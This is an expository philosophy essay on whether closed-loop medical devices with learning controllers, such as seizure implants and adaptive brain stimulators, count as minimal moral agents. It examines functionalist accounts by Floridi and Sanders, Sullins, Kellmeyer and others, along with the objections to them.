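# Whether AI-Driven Closed-Loop Devices Are Minimal Moral Agents

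## What closed-loop devices do and why their moral agency is in question

A closed-loop device measures a signal from a person's body or brain, computes a response, delivers it and then measures again, without a human deciding each step. Doctors use such devices to treat epilepsy, diabetes, Parkinson's disease and heart rhythm disorders. Many follow a rule that a person has set, but in some newer designs the rule changes with the results of past outputs. A few philosophers have argued that a device of this newer sort is a minimal moral agent, meaning that it can do wrong or infringe someone's right even though it would make no sense to blame it. Others reply that these philosophers misunderstand what acting is, or what morality requires of an agent. The dispute is mostly philosophical, but much of it depends on how the devices work.

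### Once round the loop

*Dataset of chronic intracranial EEG of epilepsy patients via responsive neurostimulation system* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings from eight patients in Hangzhou whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs. Surgeons placed electrodes in the brain where each patient's seizures began, and the clinical team switched the implant on about a month later.

From then on the implant recorded the voltage at its electrodes continuously, taking 200 samples a second. For each short stretch of signal it computed a quantity called the line length, which is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring samples:

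L = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |x_N − x_(N−1)|

Here x₁ to x_N are the voltages in a window that slides forward in time. L is small when the trace is calm and large when it swings fast and wide, as it tends to in a seizure. The doctors had set a threshold for each patient. When L rose above it, the implant registered a possible seizure and delivered a train of electrical pulses, whose strength, frequency, width and duration the doctors had also set. After a fixed pause, the cycle began again.

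Many of these stimulations are not responses to seizures. An implant that has only seconds to respond and must not miss an event needs a sensitive detector, and Feng and colleagues warn that real seizures are much rarer than the events their device recorded. Their dataset represents each week or so by the patient's busiest day, and those days average about 17 events. The RNS System, the best-known American device of this type, reacts far more often. According to *Cortical stimulation in pharmacoresistant focal epilepsies*, its users usually have between 600 and 2,000 detections a day. The most common settings in its clinical trials gave bursts of 100 to 200 milliseconds, which at one burst per detection adds up to between one and seven minutes of stimulation a day. The manufacturer, NeuroPace, puts the average at about three minutes in *The RNS System*.

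No doctor could approve 2,000 bursts a day one at a time. Instead, the patient's physician programs which patterns count as abnormal and what stimulation follows them, as *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* describes for the RNS System. In Hangzhou, doctors revised the thresholds and stimulation settings at follow-up visits, based on seizure activity in the previous two weeks.

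Every closed-loop device has the same basic parts. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists them as sensors, control algorithms and actuators (the parts that deliver the energy or drug). The philosophical argument is almost entirely about the control algorithm, or controller.

### Open-loop devices

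An open-loop device has no such feedback. It delivers output that a person set in advance, whatever the body is doing. The usual example is conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which electrodes deep in the brain supply current at a constant frequency. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) says that patients regularly visit a neurologist, who resets the stimulator according to their observable health. Early pacemakers were also open-loop. They set a fixed rhythm regardless of the heart rate, and later models made stimulation depend on the pulse, according to an interview published by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry site.

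In a sense, open-loop devices also have a feedback loop, which runs through people. The patient notices a tremor or a side effect and reports it, and the doctor adjusts a setting. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* makes the same observation about first-generation deep brain stimulation, where the feedback comes from the patient's assessment. A closed-loop device completes the loop in seconds, without the patient or the doctor.

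Three families of closed-loop device come up most often.

- Closed-loop brain stimulators include the seizure implants above and newer deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, which follow a brain rhythm associated with the symptoms and raise or lower the current to match.
- Automated insulin pumps take readings from a glucose sensor on the body and adjust the dose of insulin and its timing; one user quoted in *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease* had 300 measurements a day.
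- Implanted defibrillators monitor the heartbeat and deliver a shock when they detect a dangerously fast rhythm.

Most of the philosophical literature concerns the brain stimulators, because their output can directly alter moods, impulses and decisions. In *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) criticized this focus, using evidence about automated insulin delivery to dispute the idea that devices outside the brain raise no significant issues of agency and identity for their users.

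### Rules that stay fixed and rules that change

A closed-loop device responds to what it measures, but it need not learn. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguishes "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it gives the same result each time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs at different times.

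The Hangzhou implant has a fixed-rule controller, so its output varies from minute to minute only because brain activity does. If the threshold is 800 and the line length reaches 900, the implant stimulates. It will respond the same way to the same reading a year later unless a doctor has changed the threshold.

A learning controller also takes account of the results of its earlier outputs. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that aims to suppress the excessive brain rhythm of Parkinson's disease while using less power. Bandit algorithms are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide the pulls between trying each machine and returning to the one that has paid best so far. The controller treats each combination of stimulation frequency and amplitude as one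 of these machines. It starts with no prior training, tries different settings, records the results and comes to favour the settings that worked. It suppressed the rhythm better and used less power than rival learning methods, but this was in a computer model of the relevant brain circuits, not in a patient. Its designers say the method is transparent enough for a clinician to guide the adjustment, so people may still be able to follow what a learning controller is doing.

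| Device | What determines the output at a given moment | What changes the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-loop stimulator | The doctor's setting | The doctor, at a visit |
| Closed-loop, fixed-rule | A rule applied to the latest measurement | The doctor, at a visit |
| Closed-loop, learning | A rule applied to the latest measurement | The learning procedure, within limits that people set |

An AI-driven device does not necessarily learn while in use. Engineers can train a controller on large amounts of data and then freeze it before it reaches a patient, and the FDA includes complex classifiers among its examples of locked algorithms. The FDA also distinguishes learning from updating. An algorithm may learn a better rule well before anyone deploys the new version. A human may review the change before it is deployed, or the whole process may be automatic. The argument for moral agency is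 strongest when the process is automatic.

The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. Clinicians use it for closed-loop devices in general, so an "adaptive" deep brain stimulator may well follow a fixed rule. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for a model that keeps learning. Some philosophers make adaptability, in something close to the FDA's sense, a condition of moral agency. Reading the clinical sense into that condition would make many fixed-rule devices seem to meet it.

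### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts, rather than only moving or having effects. A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. To be morally responsible is to be open to blame or praise for what one has done. An ordinary adult has all four statuses, so everyday speech seldom separates them, but it is possible to have some without the others. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) includes two such cases.

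Flashes of lightning might set off an epileptic seizure. The storm would then have seriously interfered with someone's brain, but it is not an agent, and nobody thinks it violated the person's rights.

Suppose a cat urinates in a tank of drinking water, and someone who drinks from it becomes delirious. Unlike a storm, the cat acts, since it looks for a spot and uses it. But it does nothing wrong, because it cannot act according to moral rules. On the usual view, it is therefore an agent but not a moral agent. It is certainly a moral patient, since a person who tortured it would wrong it.

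A small child is harder to classify. A two-year-old who bites another child acts, and others can wrong the two-year-old, but hardly anyone would call the child fully responsible. People disagree about whether the bite was wrong. Some would say it was, but that the child is too young to blame. Others would say it was a bad thing to happen, but that children can't do wrong until they can grasp what wrong means. People who take the first view already accept that there can be moral agents who are not responsible for what they do, and a minimal moral agent would be one of these. It doesn't follow that a device is one too, because a two-year-old is conscious, feels pain and is beginning to understand the rule against biting, and any of these might make the difference.

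Even an adult can sometimes wrong someone without being to blame. If a guest leaves a party in your coat by honest mistake, they have infringed your right to it, but you might not blame them. In this debate, to infringe a right is to act against it, whether or not the act is justified or blameworthy. You could have blamed the guest, though, had the facts been different. The device is said to infringe rights without ever being open to blame, and whether that combination makes sense is one of the main points in dispute.

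### Why anyone asked

The question arose from a worry about consent. Many ethicists and lawyers hold that people have rights protecting their minds from interference they have not agreed to. Tesink and colleagues call these mental rights and note that people usually hold them against other moral agents. If a doctor turns up the current on an open-loop stimulator and causes a mood change the patient never consented to, the doctor has clearly used the device to infringe the patient's right.

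No person chooses each stimulation from a closed-loop implant, whether the implant follows a fixed rule or learns. With a fixed-rule implant, though, a doctor chose the rule that every stimulation applies. A learning implant's rule shifts over months of use, so it may deliver a stimulation that no doctor, designer or patient chose, either individually or by choosing the rule behind it. The user may also be unable to intervene. *Correcting the Brain?*, a paper on neurotechnology and psychiatry, contrasts the user with a driver, who can turn round if she regrets setting out. A closed-loop implant may be maintaining the same states of mind in which its user would have to reconsider.

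Suppose such an implant produces a mental effect outside anything the patient agreed to. One view is that the designer or the doctor indirectly infringed her right, but this extends a person's responsibility to events that the person neither chose nor foresaw. A second view is that nobody infringed it and she suffered a misfortune, as the person in the lightning storm did, but then her right does not cover the kind of case it seems meant for. A third view is that the device infringed it, which requires something made of electrodes and software to be a moral agent.

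Clinical research has given these questions little attention. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems and found only one with a dedicated assessment of ethical considerations. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) address a more practical part of the problem in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, arguing that patients should know whether a decision about their treatment came from human judgment, a machine's recommendation or some mixture. Patients could know this without knowing whether the machine's contribution to the decision was an act.

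### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that a closed-loop device with a learning controller is a minimal moral agent, meaning it can act wrongly and infringe the rights of the person it acts on without being conscious or open to blame. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues made an early version of this claim in October 2016, in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, where they wrote that the decision-making of a learning brain implant "certainly seems to satisfy our criteria for moral agency". Tesink and colleagues added the word "minimal" and explicitly separated moral agency from blame in a version published on 11 June 2026. They assume that such devices can be minimal moral agents, but acknowledge that the matter is unsettled.

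The claim that AI-driven closed-loop devices are minimal moral agents rests on functionalism, which holds that moral agency depends on what a system does and how it is organised, not on inner experience. Some opponents deny that a controller has even minimal agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour without human-like thought. Defenders of the standard account hold that a moral agent must act freely and understand right and wrong, which they usually take to require consciousness. On the tool view, the implant is an instrument, and the only agents are the people who design, sell, implant and program it. Even someone who accepts functionalism could doubt the claim. The devices that patients carry may not learn in the required way, and perhaps only something capable of responsibility can infringe a right. An implant that helps to produce a person's intentions may also have become part of that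 person's own agency, in which case her right against interference by others would not apply to it.

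## The functionalist account: moral agency without a mind

Anyone who claims that a device can do wrong without being conscious needs an account of moral agency that does not require consciousness. The best known is the "mind-less morality" that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent first and then a moral agent, and both definitions depend on the level of abstraction, an idea from computer science.

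### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders define an observable as a variable together with a statement of what feature of a system it stands for, and a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. They illustrate levels of abstraction with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, mentions that the thing they are discussing has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, has noticed that the engine is not the original. Carole, an economist, talks about its fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. The three are probably discussing a car, and everything they say may be true, but each describes it at a different level of abstraction.

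Some questions have no clear answer until someone specifies the level of abstraction. Instead of defining intelligence, Alan Turing specified what a judge could observe, which was a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do to pass. Floridi and Sanders treat agency the same way. At a very high level of abstraction, an agent is anything that starts a change or exerts power over something else, which does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders add three criteria that include the person and exclude the earthquake.

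They describe a system by its state, which is the value of every observable at a given moment, and by its transition rules, which take it from one state to the next.

- A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- It is autonomous if it can also change state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable if its interactions can change the transition rules themselves.

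Let s be the current state, x an input and f the transition rule. An interactive system can go from s to f(s, x). An autonomous system can go from s to a new state without an input. In an adaptable system, past interactions can replace f with a different rule g, so that the same s and x now lead to a different state.

The second criterion, autonomy, is much weaker than what ethicists usually mean by the word. A wall clock meets it, since its hands move without anyone touching them. Learning systems are distinguished from ordinary machinery mainly by the third criterion.

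### The matchbox machine

Floridi and Sanders's most detailed example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the British AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face. The coloured beads in each box stand for the available moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move.

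After the game, the operator updates every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead it played from each box. If it drew, the operator adds one more bead of that colour, and if it won, three more. Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three possible openings (corner, edge and centre). The chance of a corner opening is 4 in 12, or 33%. A win from the corner raises it to 7 in 15, or 47%, and a loss lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27%. Over many games the losing moves disappear from the boxes, until Menace never loses.

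Whether Menace is an agent depends on what one observes. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to its opponent and make moves of its own, but cannot see its style of play change, so at this level it is not adaptable. Someone who watches a long series of games sees it improve, so at this level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who watches the same games with the boxes open and the manual to hand sees that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead at random from the right box. Only the contents of the boxes change, and these are now part of the observed state, so Menace is again not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

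Floridi and Sanders's other examples include a hospital thermostat that tracks patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and an imaginary successor that could revise its own operating criteria. Another is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure under it vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures.

| System | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
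| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menace | One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Menace | A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace | The games, the boxes and the manual | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital thermostat | Patients' data, temperature, the device's state, heater control | Yes | No | No |
| Future thermostat | The same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmartPaint | Its electrical properties only | No | Yes | No |
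| SmartPaint | Its electrical properties and the vibrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row looks like a slip. Floridi and Sanders call the paint an agent because it adapts its state to the vibrations, but they define adaptability as a change of rule, not of state. If a change of state were enough, every brain implant with fixed rules would be adaptable. The clinical word "adaptive" is misleading because it has the same ambiguity.

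### From agent to moral agent

In the second step, Floridi and Sanders hold that an action is open to moral evaluation if and only if it could cause moral good or evil, and that any agent that can perform such an action is a moral agent. They leave open how to evaluate the action, which might depend on its outcome or on the intentions behind it.

They ask the reader to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital security camera. One is human and the other artificial, but the reader cannot tell which is which. Both record patients' condition, adjust the room temperature on their own initiative and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Suppose H kills a patient and W cures one. Both have done something morally important, so both are moral agents.

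So far this shows only that H and W look alike on camera, and a critic can reply that the camera misses whatever matters. Floridi and Sanders consider what it might miss, including goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that their three criteria leave out goal-directedness, even though people typically design artificial systems to fulfil some objective. Floridi and Sanders left it out on purpose. Adding it would not separate H from W, since machines can also behave in a goal-directed way, and omitting it makes the account easier to apply to groups and organisations.

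Another candidate is intention, or awareness of what one is doing. Floridi and Sanders reply that an observer has no guaranteed access to such states, even in people, and should judge by what is observable. *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) makes the same point, arguing that a test based on inner states runs into the problem of other minds because none of us can directly check that anyone else has them. I doubt that this argument is as strong as functionalists think.

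People have good indirect grounds for believing in each other's minds because they have the same kind of brain and body, but W shares neither. A property can also be required for moral agency even if it is hard to detect.

Floridi and Sanders also consider whether moral agency requires freedom. They say that both carers could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and that this is all the freedom a moral agent needs. On responsibility, they agree that blaming software would be ridiculous but deny that a moral agent must be open to blame.

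### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether a moral agent is good or evil. A function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people choose the highest number they will accept, called the tolerance. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the tolerance and evil if any action exceeds it.

For the future thermostat, the number could be the distance between patients' actual and desired well-being. Suppose nurses score a patient's warmth and sleep out of 10, the desired scores are 8 and 7, and the tolerance is 2. On a night when the actual scores are 7 and 7, the distance is 1 and the thermostat is good. If it then lets the room go cold and the scores drop to 5 and 3, the distance is

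√((8 − 5)² + (7 − 3)²) = 5

and the thermostat is evil.

Whether an agent counts as good or evil depends heavily on the tolerance. Another of their examples is an email filter that learns its user's preferences. In earlier work they counted the filter as bad if it misplaced any message, but here they suggest allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes. A filter that misplaces 4 messages in 1,000 is evil by the first standard but good by the second if the limit is 1%. In either case people supply the moral standard, and the filter doesn't need to understand it.

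The examples measure harm or poor performance, whereas the argument about brain implants concerns rights. An implant could infringe a patient's right while improving her health. A threshold could probably account for this, for instance by counting the mental effects she did not agree to and allowing none. But a threshold cannot establish that she has a right against the device, so someone would have to establish that first.

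### Sullins's robots and the question of degree

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this account but requires more. The first of his three conditions is autonomy in the engineer's sense, meaning that no other agent or user directly controls the robot. Remotely controlled machines such as the Predator drone fail this condition. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route has this kind of autonomy, but Sullins also grants it to bacteria and computer viruses, so he does not think it is enough for moral agency.

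The robot's behaviour must also be so complex that one has to explain it in everyday psychological terms, by ascribing to the robot an intention to do good or harm. Finally, the behaviour must make sense only if one assumes that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins's example is a robot nurse that acts as though it believed it had a duty to care for its patients. Neither the intention nor the belief has to be real. He adds that no such machine was available when he wrote.

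Sullins also responds to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's argument that robots lack the freedom moral agency requires. Bringsjord's example is PERI, a robot that can hold a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. PERI's program determines which it does, and adding a random element would only leave the result to chance. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices in much the same way, so the argument would disqualify people too. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands freedom from all outside causes, but it does not answer the objection that people, unlike PERI, can reflect on what shaped them.

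Sullins's conditions differ from Floridi and Sanders's in ways that matter for medical devices. He does not require learning, so a sufficiently sophisticated robot with fixed rules could pass his test and fail theirs. Menace counts as an agent on their account, at the right level of abstraction, but fails Sullins's test because nobody needs to ascribe a duty to a set of matchboxes to explain how it plays. Sullins also holds that a robot that meets all three of his conditions has moral rights and responsibilities. Tollon likewise thinks that a machine could be responsible, whether or not anyone could punish it. Floridi and Sanders, by contrast, had in mind something closer to a minimal moral agent, which can do wrong but is not open to blame.

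Moral agency might also come in degrees. Fossa (2018), in *Artificial moral agents*, contrasts a Continuity Approach, on which artificial and human moral agents do not differ significantly in kind, with a Discontinuity Approach, on which they differ essentially. If the Continuity Approach is right, the difference is presumably one of degree, and a simple device might have a little of the moral agency that people have. Fossa himself concludes that machine ethics has to assume continuity, but that discontinuity gives a clearer understanding of what artificial moral agents are.

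Sullins accepts that agency comes in degrees. The better a robot is at achieving its goals, the more agency one can ascribe to it. Floridi and Sanders's definition gives a yes-or-no answer once the level of abstraction is fixed, but later writers have loosened it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) treats the three criteria as a spectrum. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) prefers "agentic" to "agent" because it allows for systems that have the relevant properties to different extents. Degrees of agency do not necessarily imply degrees of wrongdoing. If a right protects a patient only against moral agents, applying it still requires a threshold for how much agency is enough.

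### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Floridi and Sanders themselves say that Menace is no longer an agent once someone opens the boxes and reads the manual. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, turn this into an objection by comparing the user's view of a system with the designer's. They describe an artificial agent as controlled by a table that may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They argue that a system with an unmodifiable table differs from a human being in the designer's view, and conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They also argue that the designer retains strong responsibility even if the table is fully modifiable and the system meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

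That last point is compatible with the functionalist account, since a designer can be responsible for something that a moral agent does. The first point is more damaging, and it applies to autonomy as well as adaptability. Suppose a thermostat changes colour when something in the room changes. An observer who can see only the colour would call it autonomous, because it seems to change without a stimulus, while one who can also see what it is reacting to would call it interactive but not autonomous. "Agent" then seems to mean a system whose workings the observer cannot see. This would be an odd basis for a claim about rights, because whether an implant infringed a patient's right should not depend on whether she has read its source code.

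Floridi and Sanders address relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), where they argue that one can rank levels of abstraction by how informative, coherent and explanatory the resulting descriptions are. For commercial software, they consider a level that hides the code appropriate, because users cannot inspect the code. This part of the reply is weak, because a company could then end its product's moral agency by publishing the code. An implant also probably has no single natural level, since a patient, a doctor and an engineer all have good reasons to describe it differently.

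Sullins replies more convincingly that people are not agents either at a low enough level of description, because all one can observe there is the mechanical operation of their bodies. If a complete description of a device's mechanism ruled out its agency, a complete neuroscience would rule out human agency too.

The functionalist could also repair the definition. Someone who sees only the results of many games sees one rule, f, replaced by another, g. Someone who also sees inside Menace's boxes sees a single fixed rule, F, acting on a larger state, (s, θ), where θ is the contents of the boxes. These are two descriptions of the same process. Any learning system whose rules are stored somewhere can be described in the second way, so describing a system this way does not show that no learning took place. Floridi and Sanders come close to saying this when they remark that if a system's rules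 are stored in its observable state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. That remark is hard to reconcile with their verdict on the open matchboxes.

A functionalist could drop that verdict and call a system adaptable if some part of it serves as a rule for choosing outputs and changes with the results of past outputs. Menace would then be adaptable regardless of who observed it, and a fixed-rule controller would not be. The distinction between fixed-rule and learning controllers already uses this criterion. But it is hard to say which stored values count as a rule. Many simple devices store something that affects what they do next, and a broad reading of "rule" would make many of them adaptable.

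### Does the account let in too much?

Even without that repair, the account is broad. Floridi and Sanders explicitly include animals and organisations among the possible moral agents. The cat in Tesink and colleagues' example responds to its surroundings, moves about unprompted, learns, and causes harm. On Floridi and Sanders's view, unlike the usual one, it is a moral agent, and possibly an evil one.

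In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca gives a more awkward example. He argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria, but that a tentacle is not an agent because its behaviour does not make sense on its own. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the tentacle is an agent at one level and part of an agent at another, like a department within a company. That answer is consistent, but it means that meeting the criteria does not show that something is an agent in its own right. The same applies to an implant, which is also part of a larger organism.

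Floridi and Sanders answer the general charge by saying that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. They also think the wider definition is useful. Large teams write software, often with components from elsewhere, and the result may change after release, so perhaps no individual is accountable for what it does. On their account, one can identify the software as the source of the harm and then modify, disconnect or delete it. They compare this to raising a river's banks after a flood, which does not punish the river.

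The comparison shows that the status of moral agent adds little here. People raise a river's banks, and engineers modify, disconnect and scrap faulty equipment, without calling the river or the equipment a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes a more modest term, "moral factor", for any component of a network that has moral implications, as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. Haksar, in *Agents versus recipients*, allows that robots and corporations might be moral agents, but only in a "weak sense" of the term.

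For most purposes it may not matter which term one chooses. Behdadi and Munthe call the debate practically inert, and would rather ask how far to include artificial entities in human practices that normally assume moral agency. But the choice matters for mental rights. If these rights hold only against moral agents, a mere moral factor could not infringe them. The functionalist therefore has to show that moral agency in the weak sense is enough for rights to hold against a device, and the usefulness of the wider definition does not show that.

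Floridi's recent work distinguishes machines from people more sharply. Montanucci (2026), in a review of his book titled *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, writes that he still regards AI systems as agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. But he holds that their agency differs fundamentally from ours, since it lacks intentionality, consciousness and purposes of its own. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency that succeeds without understanding anything. Public Seminar (2025) reports the related view that crediting AI with understanding is a new form of animism, like seeing faces in clouds.

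This partly answers the complaint that the account counts too many things as agents, because a device can be an agent without being anything like a person. It is also consistent with the 2004 paper, which never credited machines with understanding. But it makes the example of H and W less persuasive. If the carers differ fundamentally in their agency, a critic can reasonably ask why that difference should not affect whether they can do wrong.

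## The argument that learning brain devices are moral agents

Floridi and Sanders wrote about artificial agents in general. Kellmeyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about brain implants through a different argument, without citing Floridi and Sanders. Their 2016 article is mostly about how closed-loop devices affect patients' autonomy and who is accountable when something goes wrong. The argument for the device's own agency takes up about two of the article's eleven pages and is more qualified than the conclusion suggests.

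### Four criteria

Kellmeyer and colleagues want to compare the autonomy of people with the autonomy of computer systems, so they need a description of an autonomous agent that could fit either. They propose that such an agent must:

- interact with objects or other agents
- have a reliable capacity for making decisions
- be the actual originator of particular actions
- act in accord with its beliefs.

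They find it easy to imagine a machine that meets the first three criteria. A seizure implant, for example, interacts with a brain, has a procedure for deciding when to stimulate, and triggers the pulses itself. They also admit that a device could meet most of the criteria without anyone being strongly inclined to call it an agent. Whether a device counts as an agent therefore depends mostly on the fourth criterion.

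Kellmeyer and colleagues' test case for belief is a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning when a room warms up. They agree that the thermostat is too simple and predictable for us to say it "believes" the room is too hot, even though someone designed it to register that. They think talk of belief becomes much more plausible for a complex machine-learning system that nobody can fully predict. To the extent that it is plausible, they say, we must ascribe a limited degree of agency to the system.

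They then apply this to seizure implants. If an engineer has fixed in advance everything the implant does when it detects a seizure pattern, the implant has no autonomy. They add that few people would ascribe autonomy to a device that stimulates whenever brain activity crosses a threshold, which is a fair description of the Hangzhou implant. But an implant with a learning algorithm might draw its own inferences from the recordings and stimulate accordingly. In that case it "chose" its response (the quotation marks are theirs), in the sense that no engineer explicitly directed that response. They conclude that such adaptive decision-making implies both intelligence and autonomy, and seems to satisfy their criteria for moral agency.

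The last step of the argument, from autonomy to moral agency, is very quick. The four criteria were for autonomy, and none of them concerns harm, rights or moral rules. Kellmeyer and colleagues say early on that discussions of personal autonomy in medical ethics implicitly invoke moral agents, which may be why they take this step so easily. But those discussions are about persons, and it doesn't follow that an autonomous system is a moral agent too.

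They also limit the comparison, saying that system autonomy resembles personal autonomy only "on the level of agency". Autonomy in a broader sense includes the capacity to reflect on the moral implications of one's actions, or on whether they fit one's goals and way of life, and they do not claim that devices have this capacity. A defender of the standard account would say that this capacity is exactly what makes something a moral agent. They make a better case that a learning implant is a limited kind of agent than that it is a moral agent.

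### Is unpredictability enough?

Kellmeyer and colleagues give a lot of weight to whether engineers can predict a system's behaviour. If the engineer cannot predict it "with absolute precision", they write, we should ascribe at least some autonomy to the system. Taken literally, this criterion is far too broad, because it includes unpredictable things that are not agents, such as random number generators and double pendulums. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It obeys fixed laws, but a tiny difference in how someone releases it soon produces a completely different motion.

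Suppose an engineer adds a random number generator to the Hangzhou implant, so that each time the signal crosses the threshold, the implant delivers a pulse at one of ten strengths, set at random. The engineer can no longer predict the strength of a pulse, but the implant is no closer to choosing anything.

Even without this addition, nobody can predict the patient's brain activity well enough to say when the implant will next fire. The same problem arises with one of Kellmeyer and colleagues' own examples, observational studies in which up to 13% of patients with implanted defibrillators received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified their heart rhythm. Presumably nobody foresaw those shocks, but a device can misfire unexpectedly while applying a fixed rule.

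One could tighten the condition by asking whether the engineer can predict the output from the input. A fixed-rule implant would then correctly count as predictable, but the implant with the random number generator would still count as autonomous.

A learning system can also be predictable, which creates a problem in the other direction. An engineer can predict a learning controller's outputs by running an exact copy on the same readings with the same random numbers. It would be strange if the implant lost its autonomy when the engineer set up the copy. A bandit controller is also hardest to predict while it is trying out settings and easiest once it has found one that works, and it would be strange if it lost autonomy by getting better at its job. Similarly, a friend who always returns lost wallets is predictable, but returning them is still something she does.

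The devices that Kellmeyer and colleagues describe as having this autonomy all use machine learning, and the paper never discusses one that is merely random. They may have treated unpredictability as a sign of learning. It often is, because an engineer who writes only the learning procedure usually won't know what rule the device will learn from a particular patient's brain. If so, their argument depends on what learning adds beyond unpredictability.

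### What learning adds

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that nothing can be an agent without having learned. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism producing its behaviour must in some sense be its own. Räz thinks the mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning. On this view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent, and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how it responds.

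Räz illustrates this with a simple learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program has to move to the same place to block the attack. At first the program has no information about what the arrows mean. A learning rule then strengthens the responses that succeed, until the program reliably blocks the attack. The designers wrote the learning rule but not the response to each arrow. If the attacker had used the arrows the other way round, the same program would have learned the opposite responses. Räz describes this as a transfer of control from the designers to the program.

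This explains why the random number generator does not qualify as an agent. Its designer does not determine which number comes next, but neither does the generator in any interesting sense, because earlier numbers have no effect on later ones. The pendulum is a slightly harder case, since its motion depends on its past. But Räz holds that this is not enough for learning or control, and nothing in a pendulum registers whether a swing was successful.

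Räz claims that learning is necessary for agency, which is weaker than claiming that anything that learns is an agent. This gives a good reason to deny that a fixed-rule implant is an agent, but much less reason to think that a learning implant is one.

A theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske goes further, and it also offers a better account of belief than the one about prediction. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it, a system's output is an action if three conditions hold:

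- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because pecking in that state brings food, the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske says the state then amounts to a belief that there are red pellets in front of the bird. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, but a designer built in that connection, so on Dretske's theory the thermostat has no beliefs.

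Dretske's conditions separate thermostats from learning systems, as Kellmeyer and colleagues wanted, without referring to prediction. In a learning implant, the internal state might be a measure of the brain rhythm associated with a patient's symptoms. If the implant came to use a certain setting when that measure was high, because the setting had reduced the rhythm before, it would meet the conditions.

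Butlin reports an objection from Daniel Dennett, who asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or design set up the connection. The objection is awkward for implants because an engineer could copy the rule that one patient's implant had learned into a new implant and freeze it there. The two might respond identically for weeks, but only the first would count as acting. Butlin suggests, as part of an answer, that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, an idea he takes from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He accepts that a full defence would need more.

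Butlin also thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 system that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. It meets all three conditions but doesn't pursue any goal. During training it received the correct label after each image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives only a score, and its outputs affect the situations it faces later, so it can learn to do something because of what that makes possible afterwards. Butlin counts such systems as agents, but not systems like AlexNet.

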